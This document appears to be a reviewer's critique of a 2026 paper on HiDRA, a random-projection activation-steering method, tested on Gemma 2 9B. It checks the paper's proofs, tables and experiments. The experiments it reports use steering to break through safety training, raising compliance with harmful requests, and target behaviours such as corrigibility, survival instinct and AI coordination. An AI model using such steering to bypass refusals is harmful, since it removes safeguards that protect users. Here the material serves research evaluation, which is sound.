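*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called HiDRA. It multiplies the activation by a random matrix to get a longer list of numbers, for example 8,192 instead of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. It then applies a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope s between 0 and 1. HiDRA adds the difference of means in this larger, "lifted" space, then reverses the LeakyReLU and maps the result back to the original size.

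The idea behind this is sound. In the earlier example, activations were equally often 1 and −1 when the behaviour was present and 0 when it was absent, so the difference of means was zero. A LeakyReLU with slope 0.5 turns 1 and −1 into 1 and −0.5, whose average is 0.25, so the difference of means in the lifted space detects the behaviour.

To measure how well two classes separate, Pham and colleagues use

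R = vᵀ(S + γI)⁻¹v

where v is the difference of means, S is the covariance within the classes and γ is a small positive constant that makes the inverse exist. With a single coordinate, this is the squared gap between the averages divided by the variance plus γ.

Proposition 3.1 has three premises:

- The lifted space splits into two orthogonal parts, a linear part and a residual part.
- Within the classes, the two parts are uncorrelated, which makes S block-diagonal.
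- The difference of means splits in the same way, and an isomorphism (an invertible linear map) identifies its linear part with the original v.

The conclusion is

R(lifted) = R(original) + v_resᵀ(S_res + γI)⁻¹v_res ≥ R(original)

where v_res and S_res belong to the residual part. The inequality is strict exactly when v_res isn't zero.

The proof inverts a block-diagonal matrix one block at a time. For example, suppose that γ is negligible. A coordinate with a gap of 2 and a variance of 4 has a score of 1, and adding an uncorrelated coordinate with a gap of 1 and a variance of 2 raises the total to 1.5. In the four-step check, every line of this proof needs only algebra. The proof also holds when labels are assigned by coin toss, because in a finite sample the two groups will almost always differ slightly in the new coordinates, which raises the score.

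### Checking the premises of Proposition 3.1

Most of the algebra assumes that the parts are uncorrelated, but the inequality holds without that assumption. R is also the largest value of (w·v)² / wᵀ(S + γI)w over all directions w. If the lifted space contains an exact copy of the original space, it includes every original direction and some new ones, so the maximum can't fall.

The claim of a *strict* gain does need the premise. The residual part of a LeakyReLU consists of absolute values. If a coordinate z is positive for every example, |z| equals z and the new coordinate duplicates the old one. With a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, the formula gives a score of 2, but the true score stays at 1 (again with negligible γ). Any random direction along which all the activations fall on the same side of zero produces such a duplicate. In Pham and colleagues' own Gaussian model, z and |z| are uncorrelated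 within a class only if z's class mean is zero.

The authors could repair the proposition by dropping this premise. If B is the covariance between the linear and residual parts, the score rises exactly when

v_res − Bᵀ(S_lin + γI)⁻¹v_lin

isn't zero. This is the part of the new gap that the old coordinates don't already predict, and anyone with the activations can measure it.

The statement requires only an isomorphism, but the proof works only if the linear part is an exact copy that preserves lengths. The LeakyReLU doesn't preserve them. According to another lemma in the paper, it multiplies squared lengths in the linear part by (1 + s)²/4, or about 0.30 when s is 0.1. With a gap of 1, a variance of 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the original score is 50 and the shrunken copy's is about 23, so the lifted score is lower unless the residual part makes up the difference. The appendix also defines S by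 different formulas in the two spaces.

R measures separation along the best direction, given by linear discriminant analysis (LDA). HiDRA instead steers along the difference of means, where adding a coordinate can reduce separation. For example, if the original coordinate has a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, and the new one has a gap of 1 and a variance of 9, R rises from 1 to 1.11, but separation along the difference of means falls from 1 to (1 + 1)²/(1 + 9) = 0.4.

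The paper defends the substitution with a lemma that the cosine between the two directions is at least 1 divided by the condition number of S, the ratio of its largest variance to its smallest. If that ratio is 100, the lemma guarantees only that the cosine is at least 0.01. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues steered along both directions. The difference of means broke through safety training more often in all 12 comparisons, even though the LDA direction by construction has the higher separation score on the training examples. They suggest that estimating covariances takes more examples than they had. Either way, the result is evidence against treating R as a measure of how well a direction steers.

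Theorem 3.5 gives a lower bound on the squared length of v_res, based on the difference in total variance between the classes minus a term for the difference between their means. If the total variances are 100 and 80, then even with the most favourable constants the bound is positive only when the means are less than about 0.56 apart, although activations typically lie about 10 from their class mean. For larger gaps the bound is negative, which is uninformative because a squared length is never negative. The theorem is therefore useful in the case that motivated the method, where the means nearly coincide, but probably not for behaviours that ordinary steering already changes.

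### Checking the experiments

An appendix reports R before and after the projection for six behaviours in Gemma 2 9B.

| Behaviour | Change in R, γ = 0.01 | Change in R, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | −19% | −19% |
| Corrigibility | −28% | −28% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | −2% | +12% |
| Hallucination | +7% | +18% |
| Survival instinct | +15% | +28% |
| Sycophancy | +7% | +43% |

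According to the proposition, none of these numbers should be negative. Pham and colleagues caution that the analysis may be noisy because it uses few examples. But the inequality is algebraic and applies to any sample, and the two large drops are many times the variation between random projections. At least one premise must therefore be false for the method as they ran it. They deserve credit for including the table, since most steering papers don't report this much.

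The rises are also hard to interpret. For coordination with other AIs, the original score rises from 2,469 to 23,600 to 234,878 as γ falls from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001. With at most 2,000 activations in 3,584 dimensions, the sample doesn't vary within the classes in some directions, and in those directions the score is the squared gap divided by γ. Shuffled labels would produce the same growth. At such small γ, doubling the length of every activation nearly quadruples R, so comparing two spaces at the same γ partly compares their scales.

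The steering results are more encouraging. On 100 harmful requests, HiDRA's compliance rate was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than that of an existing method, Mean-AcT, in all five models. On multiple-choice questions, HiDRA suppressed all six behaviours more strongly than adding the ordinary difference of means did, and promoted five of them more strongly, including corrigibility, for which R fell by 28%.

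Compliance rates at two slopes also count against the proposed explanation. The squared length of v_res is proportional to (1 − s)², where s is the slope, so it is 25 times smaller at a slope of 0.9 than at 0.5. Yet Gemma 2 9B complied with 87% of requests at 0.9 and 89% at 0.5, compared with 84% under Mean-AcT. More than half of the gain over Mean-AcT remained after most of the residual signal was removed, though with 100 requests these differences amount to a few answers.

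The other result concerns m, the number of dimensions in the lifted space. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many random features, so a larger m should bring the method closer to the theory. But when HiDRA was used to suppress hallucination, the probability of the hallucinated answer rose from 0.08 with 16,384 dimensions to 0.24 with 131,072. Adding the ordinary difference of means also gave 0.24, so at the larger size HiDRA no longer suppressed hallucination better than that simpler method, although it was still slightly better at promoting it.

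The mapping back to the original space might explain this. After random errors in the lifted coordinates are mapped back, their squared length is roughly proportional to d/(m − d), where d is the original dimension. This factor is 7 for m = 4,096, 0.28 for 16,384 and 0.03 for 131,072. At m = 4,096, steering *towards* hallucination cut the probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.29 to 0.05, which suggests that the intervention was damaging the model rather than steering it. Some of HiDRA's advantage at moderate sizes could therefore come from a larger or noisier push.

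| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The lifted space splits into orthogonal parts | Proved for infinitely many random features |
| The linear part preserves lengths | False for the LeakyReLU as defined |
| The two parts are uncorrelated within the classes | Assumed, not tested |
| The residual gap is large enough to matter | Proved only when the averages nearly coincide, not measured |
| R reflects separation along the difference of means | Weak bound, with contrary experimental evidence |
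| Higher R means better steering after mapping back | Tested, with mixed results |

### Questions and a draft paragraph

ICML suggests three to five questions, limited to those whose answers would probably change the evaluation, and asks reviewers to explain how. For this paper they might be:

1. Does R still fall for corrigibility and coordination when the linear part of the lifted space has the same scale as the original, and S has the same definition in both? How much does R change with shuffled labels? A clearly larger rise for the real labels would support the explanation.
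2. Can the proposition drop the assumption of uncorrelated parts and use the part of the residual gap that the linear part doesn't predict? If that quantity is large in real activations, the proposition would deserve credit as a contribution.
3. How long is the change to the original activation under each method, and does HiDRA still do better at equal length? If not, the advantage comes from a stronger push.
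4. In the multiple-choice tests, does the probability of the opposite answer rise when the behaviour's probability falls? If both fall, the low scores may reflect a damaged model.

The paragraph on the theory could then read:

Proposition 3.1 is correct if the linear part of the lifted space preserves lengths, an assumption the proof uses but the statement omits. The inequality holds for any added features and any labels, so it is not evidence that the projection finds structure related to behaviour. In the appendix, the score falls for two of the six behaviours at every value of γ, so at least one premise fails for the method as implemented. The experiments are more persuasive than the theory because compliance rises in all five models, though by at most six points on 100 requests. I suggest presenting the proposition as motivation, removing "provably" from the abstract and adding the controls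 in questions 1 and 3.

The wording matters because the abstract says that HiDRA "can provably capture a better discriminative structure" without stating the premises. On the ICML scale, the proposition should add nothing to the significance score, and the mismatch between statement and proof should lower the soundness score until the authors correct it. The mismatch isn't a reason to reject the paper, because the method doesn't depend on the proposition and the experiments can be judged separately.

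### A decision table

The decision depends on both the proposition and how the paper uses it. Proposition 3.1 currently belongs in the third row below. If the paper restated the premises and dropped "provably", the proposition would move to the second row. If the paper instead kept the claim and made it the main argument for the method, despite the falling scores, the proposition would belong in the last row.

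| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit as a contribution | The conclusion goes well beyond the premises, and someone can check the premises or use the result | Equal class means are equivalent to no linear classifier beating a constant (*LEACE*) |
| Credit as explanation only | The result clarifies what the method does, and the paper claims no more than that | Setting several coordinates gives the same result in any order (Ogasawara and colleagues) |
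| Request rewording | The result is correct or easily corrected, but the paper omits its conditions or says that experiments confirm something that couldn't have failed | "Provably" in the abstract (Pham and colleagues); "validate" for a theorem true of all data (Im and Li) |
| Count against the paper | A main claim depends on the result, and the proof establishes less than the claim or a premise is false in a way that matters | Equivalence on every prompt, argued from a linear approximation at one prompt (Venkatesh and Kurapath) |
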